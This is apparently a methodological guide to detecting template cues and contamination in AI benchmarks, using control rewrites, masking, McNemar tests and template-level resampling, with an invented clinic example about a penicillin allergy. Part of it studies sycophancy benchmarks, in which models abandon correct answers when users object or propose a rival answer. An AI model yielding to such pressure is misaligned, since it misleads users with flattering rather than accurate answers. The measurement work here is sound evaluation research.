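A score near 50% shows only that this classifier found no template cues. Namjoo and colleagues cite a fine-tuned language model that reached 83% on TruthfulQA-v2 without seeing the questions. More powerful classifiers find more, but their results are harder to interpret because a language model may have learned in training which answer is true.

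Builders can also easily explain away a bad result after seeing it, so they should choose the pass mark first. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) set its pass mark in advance when studying whether a text was part of a model's training data. Six of its comparisons failed the check because a classifier given only the texts had an AUC of about 0.95 on them. The paper draws its main conclusions from comparisons where the classifier's AUC was between 0.48 and 0.54.

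The same idea works with a full language model that is given no memory. *DolphinBench* (2026) requires each of its tests to be solvable with perfect memory and unsolvable without it. To enforce the second condition, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only the trigger, five times for each item, and discarded items for which it guessed the reminder.

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model answered 19 of 100 memory questions correctly without memory, and the same 19 plus 18 more with it. About half of its 37 correct answers may therefore not have needed the memory, although the two runs used different prompts. Running the questions without memory can identify answers that the model can guess, but it can't detect a phrase that leads a retriever to the gold entry.

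### Retrievers that see only the template

The builder can look for that kind of cue by replacing every content word with the same placeholder and running a retriever on what remains. Dana's request becomes "Given the safety constraint, X X's X X", her allergy note becomes "Safety constraint: X is X to X" and the note about appointments becomes "X X X X". Nothing about drugs or allergies is left, so any success above chance must come from the template or another feature that survives the masking, such as length.

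Suppose each store in a benchmark has ten entries, one of them gold, so chance recall@1 is 10%. If the template-only retriever reaches 70%, the benchmark has a serious template cue. A phrase would produce that score if it identified the gold entry in two thirds of the stores and gave no help in the rest, since 2/3 + 1/3 × 10% = 70%.

Masked entries are often identical, so the retriever must break ties at random. If it returns tied entries in storage order and the generator always stores the gold entry first, the score will be high even without a template cue. The builder also has to decide which words count as content. Masking "constraint" along with the drug names would hide the cue the test is meant to find.

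The 70% result shows that the cue is available, but not that the tested systems used it. One system might find Dana's note by matching "safety constraint" and another by connecting amoxicillin with penicillin. Both would rank the same note first. They could even succeed and fail on the same items as the template-only retriever if the items with the clearest template also had the clearest content. Telling the two systems apart requires rewriting the items without the phrase.

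Removing the features that measure shared words from a system is only a partial test for template cues. Pan (2026), in *ConvMemory*, trained a small model to reorder retrieved memories, then retrained it without those features. Recall@10 on LoCoMo, a public set of long conversations, fell from 0.747 to 0.658. The drop shows that the model used shared words, but not whether they were template words or content words.

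A benchmark can still contain cues when its template-only score is at chance, because masking can remove them. In Huang's synthetic test, the distractors used a separate vocabulary, which masking would have deleted. Huang exposed this cue by keeping the entries intact and asking a question that named no fact, so both the masked and intact tests are worth running.

### Two audits by benchmark builders

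Pan also built synthetic memory benchmarks and reports that version after version failed because a trivial method could recover the gold answer, for instance by choosing the most recent entry or using an entry's position in the store. Pan argues that the process that generates the questions also creates a simple rule for answering them. These cues inflate scores in the same way as repeated phrases, but a template-only retriever could miss them.

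On the best version, Pan's full method put the right entry first for 73.6% of questions about the present, the same as a simpler variant without its date filter. For questions about a past date, the full method reached 94.8%, but this depended on a hand-written rule that used the date given in the question. Pan therefore reports the two kinds of question separately, and recommends comparing any gain on synthetic data with baselines that use recency, position or a detector equivalent to the answer key. Pan gives no scores for the earlier versions and notes that nobody has independently audited the report.

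Bhandari and colleagues give before-and-after figures for five fixes to their benchmark. The most serious fault was in a template that asked whether a fact had changed. The template could include the fact itself, and 104 of the 1,200 queries (8.7%) contained their own answer. If all 104 came from that template, which supplied a third of the queries, about a quarter of its queries contained their answer.

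The new template asks only whether, for example, someone's food preference has changed recently. Because a language model then rewords each query, Bhandari and colleagues also told it not to mention the answer and added a program that rejects any query containing the answer's exact text. No exact-text leaks remained, but the program would not catch a paraphrased answer.

Two of the other fixes reduced repetition. Bhandari and colleagues gave each of the 20 test instances its own pool of memories, because the instances had previously shared five pools and so amounted to only five independent samples. They also stopped the generator from repeatedly choosing the same memories within an instance, which raised the share of distinct queries from about 65% to an average of 96%.

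The fourth fix added outdated facts to the early part of the test, where every fact had still been valid. This lowered the score for always answering "still valid" from 70.0% to 63.6%. The fifth fix extended the automatic validation to cover the faults they had found. The old validation had reported no errors, even though 104 answers were visible.

Trivial baselines still did well on part of the repaired benchmark. In judging whether a fact was out of date, a random control scored 84.1% and a language model with no access to the memories scored 95.2%, compared with 82.3% for Bhandari and colleagues' proposed memory system. The language model may have relied partly on common sense, for example by guessing that a person's location changes sooner than their occupation. But a score on this task does not measure memory if a model can reach it without the memories.

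## Writing rewrites that remove the cue and keep the task

To test whether a system uses a template cue, the builder needs a rewrite stress test, which runs the same system on items reworded to remove the cue but keep the task and its answer. A lower score on the reworded items doesn't prove that the system relied on the cue, because the new wording may also be harder to read, omit a detail or change the task.

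Each item therefore needs one rewrite that removes the template cue and a control rewrite that changes about as much of the text but keeps the cue. A system that does worse on both probably has trouble with rewording in general, while one that does worse only when the cue is removed was probably relying on it.

### Rewriting Dana's item

The builder starts by writing down the suspected cue. In the invented clinic example, it is the phrase "safety constraint".

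The writer then lists the details that must not change, which are the entities, the numbers, the decisive fact and the correct action. For Dana, the list contains her name, the drug amoxicillin, her allergy (penicillin in one member of the pair, pollen in the other) and the correct action for each allergy. It would also include the dose if the request gave one.

The builder then writes both rewrites.

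| Version | Note | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Safety constraint: Dana is allergic to penicillin" | "Given the safety constraint, draft Dana's amoxicillin order" |
| Control rewrite | "Safety constraint: Dana has a penicillin allergy" | "Given the safety constraint, write Dana's amoxicillin order" |
| Cue-removing rewrite | "Dana has a penicillin allergy" | "In the usual format, write Dana's amoxicillin order" |

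The two rewrites make the same edits, except that only one removes the cue. In the request, the builder replaces "Given the safety constraint" with four neutral words, so the length and the position of the other words stay the same. In the note, the builder deletes the prefix without replacing it, because the clinic's other notes have no prefix and a new one would also mark the gold entry. For the other member of the pair, the builder changes only the word "penicillin" to "pollen".

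A script can check much of this. It can confirm that each name and drug occurs as often as in the original, that "safety constraint" appears once in each text of the control rewrite and never in the cue-removing rewrite, and that the two members of the pair differ in a single word. It can also recalculate the word overlap. The Jaccard coefficient between the request and the gold entry stays at 3/8 in the control rewrite and falls to 1/8 in the cue-removing rewrite, close to the request's 1/9 overlap with the note about morning appointments.

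A second model then reads the note and the request together and states what the assistant should do and why. Its answer should match the list for every version. The second model should not be one of the systems under test, or the model that wrote the rewrites, since that model would have the same blind spots when checking them.

Finally, a person reads the two kinds of rewrite in random order, without knowing which is which or how any system scored. A reader who had seen the scores might look for faults only in the items that spoiled the result. For each rewrite, the reader marks whether the fact and the correct action are unchanged and whether a doctor might write the sentence. If either rewrite of an item fails, the builder repairs it or drops the item from both sets, so the sets still contain the same items.

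### Rewording the request, the stored entries or both

BM25 gains from the phrase only when both texts contain it, so deleting it from the request, the note or both removes the whole gain. The three choices have different side effects.

Rewording only the request leaves the store unchanged, so any change in the ranking must come from the request. This can't expose a template that sets the gold entry apart, because Dana's note still begins with "Safety constraint:" and the others don't. Rewording only the entries removes both that label and the wording shared with the request, but the request then refers to a constraint in words that no note uses. Rewording both shows how the system performs without the template.

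A builder who runs all four combinations, with the phrase kept or removed in the request and in the note, can also see how the cue worked. If a dense retriever does as badly with the phrase removed from only the request as with it removed from both texts, it was matching the phrase. If it does even worse when the phrase is removed from the note too, the phrase was also helping in some other way, perhaps by making the gold entry stand out.

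A rewrite of the gold entries needs to cover the distractors too. If a language model rewords only the gold entries and the distractors keep the old template, the gold entries will stand out by their style, much as they did by their vocabulary in Huang's synthetic test.

The wording can also affect safety results directly, because the language model that writes the answer reads it too. "Given the safety constraint" signals that a constraint exists, so the model may ask about one even if the retriever missed the note. To separate this effect from retrieval, the builder can give the model the right note directly with each wording and compare its actions.

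### The missing arm

An edit meant to change one thing often changes another. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found two cases of this in SycEval, a benchmark for sycophancy (a model's tendency to give up an answer because the user objects). The SycEval paper compared objections raised before the model answered with objections raised afterwards. On mathematics questions, it reported 61.75% sycophancy for early objections and 56.52% for late ones, and attributed the gap to timing.

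But the templates also differ in content. The mildest late objection is "I think you are wrong are you sure?" An early objection comes before the model has answered, so its template proposes a rival answer. The gap could come from the timing, the proposed answer or both. Reanalysing the scores can't separate them, because SycEval has no condition that changes one without the other.

Gupta and colleagues created that missing condition by adding "I think the answer is [X]" to the late objection. Comparing the new version with the original late objection gives the effect of proposing an answer, and comparing it with the early objection gives the effect of timing. The table shows the percentage-point change in the follow rate, which is the share of replies whose final answer is the one the user is pushing.

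| Model and format | Proposing an answer | Objecting early instead of late |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

Objections that proposed an answer raised the follow rate in every case. When both the early and late objections proposed an answer, the early ones had less influence in three of the five cases. SycEval reported the opposite. For Qwen2.5-3B, the effects of proposing an answer and of timing add up to +31.4 points, and without the previously missing arm, the whole difference would have looked like an effect of timing.

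SycEval has four strengths of objection, and at the two strongest the late objection already proposes an answer. If the proposed answer causes the gap, adding one to the late objection should matter only at the two weakest levels. In the free-form test of Llama-3.1-8B, adding one raised the follow rate by 49.5 and 47.5 points at those two levels and by a few points, not significantly, at the others. SycEval's published figures pool all four levels, so the proposed answer could have inflated the gap but may not explain all of it. SycEval also tested proprietary models, while Gupta and colleagues used three small open ones.

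The new arm matches the early and late objections on whether they propose an answer, but not on phrasing, so the timing comparison still isn't perfectly controlled. In the multiple-choice format, the early objection is a question about why the answer is X, whereas the late one is a statement that the answer is X and the model is wrong.

The same argument applies to an earlier rewrite of Dana's note, "Dana came out in hives after penicillin". It dropped both the word "allergic" and the phrase "safety constraint", so a system that fails on it may have needed the phrase or may not have connected hives with an allergy. To separate these explanations, the table of Dana's rewrites includes "Dana has a penicillin allergy", which keeps the allergy and drops only the phrase. The note about hives is still worth running as a separate, harder test.

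### Moving an instruction or an answer

In their other audit, Gupta and colleagues moved the instruction on reply format, such as answering with a single letter, from the user's objection to the original question. On the 36 questions that Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B had both first answered correctly, this raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B abandoned its answer by 19.0 points and lowered Qwen3-4B's rate by 7.8. The 7.8-point drop isn't significant by itself, and Qwen2.5-3B's increase is only 14.3 points on all 42 questions it had first answered correctly. The difference between the two models' changes is significant (p = 0.0059), so the position of one instruction could change how a benchmark ranks them.

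The two instructions were worded differently, so Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in the free-form format using the same sentence for both. Llama-3.1-8B gave in 5.1 points less often when the sentence was in the question. Qwen3-4B's rate changed by 0.7 points, within the range they had set in advance as negligible.

Deleting a cue can shift instructions in the same way, which is another reason to replace it with neutral words. Gupta and colleagues used "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening", which contains no instruction and is within one token of the length of one of their instructions.

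They also checked the model that graded the free-form replies, and a model that vets rewrites needs the same check. Four people labelled 48 replies without seeing the grading model's verdicts. The model's agreement with the majority had a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The average kappa between pairs of people was 0.63.

The position of the answer itself can change when a builder removes a cue. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, tested how Google's Gemma 4-e4b model chooses between two short documents that recommend different answers. The suspected cue was the pattern "is [answer]", which might prompt the model to copy the word that follows. These are two of the wordings:

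- With the cue: "Official guidelines state that for project planning, the required configuration is [answer]."
- Without it: "[answer] is the required configuration for project planning, per official guidelines."

The rewrite keeps the claim and nearly all the words, but it moves the answer from the end of the sentence to the beginning and the guidelines to the end. With the cue-free wordings, the model's choice depended more on whether a document was presented as an official guideline or a recent update, by 0.539 on Fitch's log-odds scale. Fitch attributes the increase to the removal of the cue, but the answer's new position could also have caused it. The wording "Official guidelines for project planning require [answer]" would remove the cue and keep the answer at the end.

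Fitch labels several comparisons in the study as confounded, including one in which two changes partly offset each other. The starting pair of documents had neutral headings and identical wording apart from the answer. Removing the cue strengthened the model's preference for the first document by 0.400. Giving the two documents different sentence structures then weakened it by 0.250. Comparing the starting pair with the final pair gives a difference of only 0.150, which is not significant, and someone who saw only that figure might conclude that neither change matters.

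The effect of removing the cue also depended on the surrounding text. When headings presented the documents as a guideline and an update, removing the cue had no detectable effect on the preference for the first document. These results come from one model and 13 pairs of answer words, but they are a reason to test removing a cue in more than one setting.

### Rules that a script can enforce

Fitch's program counts the cues in every prompt and stops if the number is wrong. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, enforced a longer list of rules. They were looking for circuits, the parts of a neural network that carry out a particular task, and wanted results that didn't depend on the prompts' wording.

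Their prompts come in pairs. One prompt is "Ashgabat, the capital of", which the model should complete with "Turkmenistan", and its partner uses Thimphu and Bhutan instead. Most prompts have five paraphrases, each of which has to satisfy five rules. Most of these rules also apply to Dana's item.

| Rule | Equivalent in Dana's item |
|---|---|
| The prompt ends with the same token as the original | The request still ends by asking for the amoxicillin order |
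| The decisive entity occurs as often as in the original | "Penicillin" occurs once in the note |
| The two members differ only at the decisive word, with identical characters before and after it | Only "penicillin" and "pollen" differ |
| The surrounding text contains no word that gives away the answer | The request doesn't mention an allergy |
| The surrounding text introduces no new source, such as a journalist | The note doesn't begin "According to her sister" |

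Claude, a language model, drafted the paraphrase templates and the checking scripts. The researchers read every template, edited or rejected the faulty ones, and ran the scripts on every pair. They preferred fixed templates to free paraphrasing because a language model may swap a name for a pronoun, drop a modifier, or change the word order, and a script can't easily catch all of these changes in free text.

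Zhang and colleagues' description is not fully consistent. The last rule bans words such as "journalist", "biographer" and "narrator", but the settings they list for some tasks include a journalist's column and accounts by a biographer and a narrator. Either the rule covers only some tasks or the check missed these settings.

Fixed paraphrases also have a drawback for retrieval benchmarks because they are themselves templates. One task in *Beyond Patching* has eight base sentences and 40 paraphrase templates. These add variety, but if a new template puts the same phrase in a request and its gold entry, the builder has replaced one cue with another. The builder should therefore rerun the phrase counts and the template-only retriever on the rewritten items.

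### Paraphrases ranked by distance

A benchmark builder who doesn't suspect a specific cue can make the wording progressively less like the original and see when the score falls. *SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did this with four text-to-SQL benchmarks, in which a model turns a question into a database query. The aim was to test whether models did well because the benchmark's questions were in their training data.

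GPT-5 wrote ten versions of each question. A parser turned every version into a tree of grammatical relations, and a program counted how many words it had to insert, delete or substitute to turn that tree into the original question's tree. The researchers ranked the versions by this count, called the tree edit distance, from 1 (closest) to 10. They discarded versions whose vectors were too unlike the original's. In the two benchmarks made of dialogues, they reworded only the user's final question, so the context stayed the same.

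Six models then answered the original and reworded questions. For each model, Safarzadeh and colleagues calculated Kendall's τ between the rank and the change in accuracy. Ten ranks give 45 pairs, and τ is −1 if the more distant version has the lower accuracy in every pair. A τ of 0 means no consistent trend.

| Benchmark | Released | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | −0.89 |
| SParC | June 2019 | −0.76 |
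| CoSQL | October 2019 | −0.71 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | −0.35 |

τ measures how steadily accuracy falls, not how far, so the size of the drop also matters. On Spider, every model lost more than 10 points by ranks 8 to 10, while on BIRD accuracy stayed close to its original level. Safarzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that models had seen more of the older benchmarks, and argue that a general weakness with paraphrases would have shown up on all four benchmarks. They acknowledge that the benchmarks may also differ in difficulty and style, so age is only one possible explanation.

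Safarzadeh and colleagues ruled out some simpler causes of the drop in accuracy. Distant versions were not much longer than close ones, and for the one model they plotted, accuracy still fell with rank among versions that had similar word overlap with the original. Accuracy also fell with distance when LLaMA-4 Maverick wrote the Spider paraphrases instead of GPT-5. The three models tested lost 6.2 to 8.0 points at rank 10. The researchers call this comparable to the losses with GPT-5's paraphrases, but it is less than they report for those, so the size of the effect may depend partly on which model writes the paraphrases.

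People also compared 300 of the Spider paraphrases with their originals, without knowing the ranks. They judged more than 85% to be equivalent in meaning, with no trend across ranks 1, 5 and 10. Faults in the rest could lower accuracy by a few points at every rank, but if they are equally common at each rank, they can't easily explain why it keeps falling. The other three benchmarks had no such check.

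When the builder suspects a cue, measuring how much a rewrite differs from the original can't replace a control rewrite. One version of Dana's request could change nearly every other word and still contain "safety constraint", while another could remove only that phrase.

### Reworded questions and scrubbed documents

In a backtest, a model forecasts events that have already happened, so it may score well because its training data included the outcome. A reworded question must not reveal the outcome either. For example, "Will the bill pass by June?" leaves open whether the bill ever passes, but "Will the bill's passage come by June?" suggests that it passes at some point.

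Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried to detect memorised outcomes with eight paraphrases of each of 560 questions. The model gave at least six valid forecasts for 552 of the questions. Partial memorisation should make the average forecast correlate with its remaining error. They found this correlation with one method of calibrating the forecasts but not with another, so the test failed a condition they had set in advance. Even a clear result would have shown only that some outcomes had leaked, not how much this had raised the score.

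Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on a 95-million-token collection that included news-style documents about the forecasting questions. Both copies received the same collection, except that the second copy's documents were rewritten to remove the outcomes while matching the originals on source, topic and length.

For questions with no outcome documents, the two copies' Brier scores (the squared error of a probability) were almost the same, with a difference of −0.003. With 64 outcome documents per question, the copy that had read the outcomes was better by 0.063. Everything except the outcomes was meant to match, so this difference estimates how much reading them improved the forecasts.

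One feature of the documents, the outcome, was not balanced. It was "no" in 83% of cases, so the first copy also learned to lean towards "no" on other questions. A builder who rewords stored notes should check for the same problem, for example by making sure the new wording doesn't sound more cautious than the old in both members of a pair.

### How rewrites go wrong

A rewrite can lose a fact without looking wrong. One BIRD question asks how many active and closed "District Community Day Schools" there are in a Californian county. All ten paraphrases published in *SPENCE* ask only about "schools". The prompt printed in the paper contains the database's structure and the correct query but not the original question, which may be why the type of school disappeared. In Dana's case, "Dana reacts badly to some antibiotics" would have the same fault, since the assistant could no longer tell whether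 amoxicillin was safe.

A rewrite can also change the task. One Spider question asks for the distinct countries that singers over 20 come from, but a paraphrase of it asks how many countries there are. The model wrote a query that counted the countries, which correctly answers the paraphrase but is wrong by the original answer key. The wrong score would look like a failure to cope with new wording.

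Other rewrites add a hint. A BIRD question mentions the "Elementary School District", and its paraphrases replace this with the database code for that type of district, 52. The model no longer has to work out the code, although it may already have had it, since Safarzadeh and colleagues trace the code to evidence supplied with the database. If many paraphrases did this, the hints could offset the harder wording and keep BIRD's scores up. The note "Dana can't take amoxicillin" would add the same kind of hint. It would remove the need to know that amoxicillin is a penicillin and give BM25 a new word to match.

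Deleting a word can leave an unnatural sentence. To see whether the word "CONCISE" affected sycophancy, Gupta and colleagues removed it from "Just give me the correct answer with a CONCISE response", leaving a request for "the correct answer with a response". Qwen2.5-3B gave up 43.5% of its correct answers with the word and 30.7% without it, but either the missing word or the odd sentence may have caused the change. Dana's pair has a subtler problem, because "came out in hives after penicillin" is natural and "came out in hives after pollen" is not. When only one member of a pair sounds odd, the oddness is a clue to the answer. "Penicillin gives Dana hives" avoids this because "pollen" fits equally well.

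Finally, a language model that does the rewriting can replace the old template with its own repeated phrasing. The ten paraphrases of the question about Californian schools have only four openings: "How many schools in", "Can you", "What is the" and "Provide". If one model rewords both the requests and the notes, it may also choose the same synonym in each, and a retriever can match that synonym as easily as it matched "safety constraint". Using several models or people helps, as does having someone who hasn't seen the new notes reword the requests.

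## Calculating how much of a score came from the template

Rewording can change a retriever's score even when the original items had no template cue, because the new words may match the gold entries better or worse than the old ones. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, Kotte (2026) had a language model rewrite the queries of three public benchmarks to make them clearer, then ran dense retrievers on both versions. On average, nDCG@10 fell by a relative 9.0% on FiQA (finance questions), rose by a relative 5.1% on TREC-COVID (questions about the pandemic) and barely changed on SciFact (scientific claims). One retriever's score on FiQA, for example, fell from 0.500 to 0.448.

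Kotte traces the differences to vocabulary. One FiQA query asked whether it was possible to "transfer" stock into a retirement account. The rewrite used "rollover" instead, but the relevant document used only "transfer", and the query's score fell from 1 to 0. On TREC-COVID, a rewrite changed "2019-nCOV" to "COVID-19", the usual name in the collection, and the score rose from 0.32 to 0.87.

The amount of rewording doesn't explain the results. On FiQA, about 95% of rewrites replaced at least one word, whether the score rose, fell or stayed the same. Kotte's explanation rests on examples and correlations. The TREC-COVID gain comes from only 50 queries and isn't significant after correction for testing three datasets. Some losses also had other causes, such as a rewrite that turned a personal finance question into one about e-commerce.

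A person asking about a retirement account might well type "transfer", so the loss on that query is not a template artefact. A control rewrite should therefore replace the same content words as the cue-removing rewrite, as Dana's does.

Paraphrasing can also change scores a great deal in tests without retrieval. Xiao and Cheng (2026) warn in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* that someone could mistake the effect of paraphrasing on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, for a sign that models had trained on the test. Opoku and Banahene (2026) put that effect at about 21 percentage points for uncontaminated models in *CleanScore*.

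### An example with 200 items

In an invented example, a builder measures the recall@1 of two retrievers on 200 requests, each with one gold entry. Every item has a control rewrite and a cue-removing rewrite.

| | Retriever A | Retriever B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% (180 items) | 80% (160 items) |
| Control rewrite | 86% (172 items) | 79% (158 items) |
| Cue-removing rewrite | 65% (130 items) | 75% (150 items) |
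| Loss from rewording (original minus control) | 4 points | 1 point |
| Cue-specific loss (control minus cue-removing) | 21 points | 4 points |

A's score falls by 25 points in total. Rewording lowers it by 4 points even when the cue stays in, so only the other 21 points, the loss specific to the cue, are evidence of a template artefact.

A leads B by 10 points on the original items and trails by 10 on the cue-removing rewrites. Of that 20-point swing, 17 points come from A's larger cue-specific loss and 3 from its greater sensitivity to rewording.

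A's 65% is lower than its original score would be without the cue, because rewording also reduced it. Subtracting only the cue-specific losses from the original scores gives 69% for A and 76% for B, so A would trail by 7 points. This estimate assumes that the cue raises scores by the same amount in the original wording as in the control wording.

### Testing the loss on the same items

The builder has A's result on both rewrites of every item and can count how often they differ.

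| | Cue-removing rewrite right | Cue-removing rewrite wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Control rewrite right | 122 | 50 |
| Control rewrite wrong | 8 | 20 |

McNemar's test uses only the 58 items whose results differ. If removing the cue made no difference, losses and gains should be about equally common, with 29 of each expected. With b losses and c gains, the statistic, as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives it, is

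χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (50 − 8)² / (50 + 8) = 42² / 58 = 30.4

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the items were independent, a value of 30.4 or higher would occur by chance less than once in ten million tests. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) applies a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring. That gives 29.0, so the correction makes no practical difference here.

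The choice between the usual and exact McNemar tests can matter in close cases. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared two models whose scores on 10,042 HellaSwag items differed by 0.46 points. The usual test gave p = 0.049, while an exact version gave p = 0.054.

A confidence interval shows how large the loss might be. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the difference for each item and then the standard error of those differences. Each item counts as +1 if A lost it, −1 if A gained it and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.21 and the standard error is 0.035, so the 95% interval runs from 14 to 28 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different items would give a larger standard error of 0.042.

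Suppose B lost 14 items and gained 6. Its statistic is 8²/20, or 3.2, which is not significant. B may still have used the cue, because the interval for its loss runs from −0.3 to 8.3 points. By Kotawala's formula, the true loss would have to be about 6 points for a test like this to detect it 80% of the time.

To test whether A relied on the cue more than B did, the builder subtracts B's difference from A's on each item and applies Miller's method to the results. This test is needed because a significant result for A and a non-significant one for B don't establish that A relied on it more.

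### Why 200 items from ten templates are not 200 observations

The calculations so far treat the items as independent, but items from the same template share its cues. If the builder made the 200 items from ten templates, with 20 items each, they may give much less information than 200 independent items would.

The table shows two invented ways A's net loss of 42 items could be distributed. Both have 50 losses and 8 gains in total.

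| | Loss spread over all templates | Loss in three templates |
|---|---|---|
| Net items lost per template | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7 | 14, 14, 14 and seven zeros |
| Cue-specific loss | 21 points | 21 points |
| 95% interval, resampling items | 14 to 28 | 14 to 28 |
| 95% interval, resampling templates | about 15 to 27 | 0 to 42 |

To resample by template, the builder draws ten templates at random from the original ten, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each draw, the builder includes all the template's items, with their results on both rewrites. The builder then calculates the cue-specific loss for this set and repeats the process, say, 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these losses form the interval.

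In the right-hand case, a draw with no affected templates gives a loss of 0 points, and a draw with six affected templates gives a loss of 42. Resampling single items would almost never produce either result, because each resample mixes items from all ten templates.

Miller also gives a formula that needs no resampling:

SE = (1/n) √[ Σ over templates (Σ over items in the template (d − d̄))² ]

Here d is an item's difference, d̄ is the average difference and n is the number of items. Summing within each template before squaring makes gains or losses shared by its items add up. The templates lose 4.2 items on average, so the three affected templates deviate from that average by 9.8 items and the other seven by −4.2. The standard error is (√411.6)/200, or 10.1 points, compared with 3.5 points if the items were independent.

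The design effect is another way to express this. *GYROval* (2026) gives it as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between items from the same template. In the right-hand case, ρ is about 0.39 and the design effect is about 8.4, so the 200 items provide about as much information as 24 independent ones.

Real benchmarks vary in how much grouping matters:

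- In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), resampling 200 groups instead of 1,200 comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider and left the ranking of models unchanged.
- In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), 500 simulated respondents came from only 57 to 120 distinct prompts. Resampling by prompt made the median interval 2.27 times as wide, but no conclusion changed.
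- Miller found that grouping the questions by passage roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, which has many questions per passage.
- Kotawala compared neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in 14 subjects. Grouping the questions by subject raised the number of gaps too small for the test to resolve from four to six out of nine.

Ten templates are also too few for these methods to be fully reliable. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, because estimated standard errors tend to be too small with fewer. A test based on sign changes is an alternative, and *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that works with as few as five groups.

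The builder calculates one loss per template, then tries every combination of plus and minus signs on the ten losses. If the cue had no effect, positive and negative losses would be equally likely, so the p-value is the share of the 1,024 combinations that give a total at least as far from zero as the real one. When all ten templates show a loss, only two combinations give a total that large, and p is 0.002. When only three templates show a loss, a quarter of the combinations do, and p is 0.25.

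The result of 0.25 means the builder can't confidently predict a loss on new templates. It doesn't show that the three affected templates are sound, since each lost 14 of its 20 items. Dropping one template at a time and recalculating would show which ones affect the result. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this alongside resampling for a benchmark of 300 safe and unsafe pairs from 43 template families.

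### CleanScore's controls and bounds

Even a precisely estimated cue-specific loss may not be due to the missing cue, because the rewrites that remove the cue may also be harder than the control rewrites in some other way. *CleanScore* gives a method of adjusting for such differences. It addresses contamination, in which a model does well on published questions because it saw them in training.

Opoku and Banahene took 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A language model wrote two fresh versions of each with the same facts and answer. Opoku and Banahene then calculated Δ, the average score on the published versions minus the average on the fresh ones. It has two parts:

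Δ = τ + b

Here τ is the advantage from having seen the published wording and b is the gap that rewording would cause anyway. The scores give only their sum, so Opoku and Banahene estimated b with negative controls, which are questions that no model could have seen. They wrote 60 arithmetic and 40 science questions, kept them private and had them reworded under the same rules. Any average gap on these questions, b_C, must come from rewording or chance.

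The rewording gap on the published questions may differ from b_C. Opoku and Banahene assume that it differs by at most ρ, which they call the transport radius, and report results for several values of ρ. If Δ lies between Δ_low and Δ_high, and b_C between C_low and C_high, then τ lies between

Δ_low − C_high − ρ and Δ_high − C_low + ρ

For the model SmolLM2-1.7B on GSM8K, Δ was 4.5 points and b_C was 0. With ρ at 2 points, their main choice, τ could be anywhere from about −18 to +27 points. This range is wide mostly because there were only 60 control questions.

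The same calculation works for retriever A. Its control rewrites use the same items as the cue-removing ones, so the builder doesn't have to assume that two sets of questions behave alike. If the cue-removing rewrites might still be up to 5 points harder or easier for reasons unrelated to the cue, the item-level interval of 14 to 28 points widens to 9 to 33. The unrelated difference would have to reach 14 points before the interval included zero.

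Opoku and Banahene tested five open models on GSM8K and ARC. The ten gaps ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and none met their rule for claiming an advantage, which requires the intervals for both Δ and τ to exclude zero. The rule is strict enough that, in simulations with a true advantage of 10 points, it detected the advantage in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits. Requiring only the interval for Δ to exclude zero detected it in at least 96%. Opoku and Banahene recommend using at least as many control questions as audited ones.

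Ignoring the uncertainty in the controls would have been worse. On ARC, SmolLM2-1.7B had a gap of 1.5 points on the published questions and −8.8 points on the 40 controls. Treating the −8.8 as exact would have produced an apparent advantage of 5 to 15 points.

### Finding rewrites that are harder or give hints

Opoku and Banahene also used the models' answers to look for faulty rewrites. A rewrite that omits a needed fact should cause several models to fail on the same question, so they counted the questions on which at least two of the five models got the published version right and both fresh versions wrong. They compared this count with the number expected if each model's failures occurred on random questions. They counted the reverse pattern to find rewrites that leaked a hint.

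| Benchmark | Pattern | Observed | Expected | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Rewrites harder | 4 | 3.4 | 0.45 |
| GSM8K | Rewrites easier | 2 | 3.3 | 0.88 |
| ARC | Rewrites harder | 3 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| ARC | Rewrites easier | 0 | 0.3 | 1.00 |

Only the ARC rewrites showed signs of being harder. Opoku and Banahene found no missing facts or added hints in the three questions, but one rewrite was ungrammatical. All three questions were short or vague, so small changes in wording could easily change a model's choice. The test can miss a fault that affects only one model.

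A builder studying a template cue should run the count for harder rewrites on the control versions. On the versions that remove the cue, several retrievers might fail on an item because the cue is gone, which would produce the same pattern as a harder rewrite.

### What a rewrite can miss

Opoku and Banahene also checked how much contamination their method could miss. They trained four small models on the published wording of 100 GSM8K questions. Relative to questions left out of training, the models gained 25 points on the published wording and 19 points on rewrites they had never seen. Comparing the two versions would reveal only the 6-point difference. About 76% of the gain carried over to the rewrites, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%.

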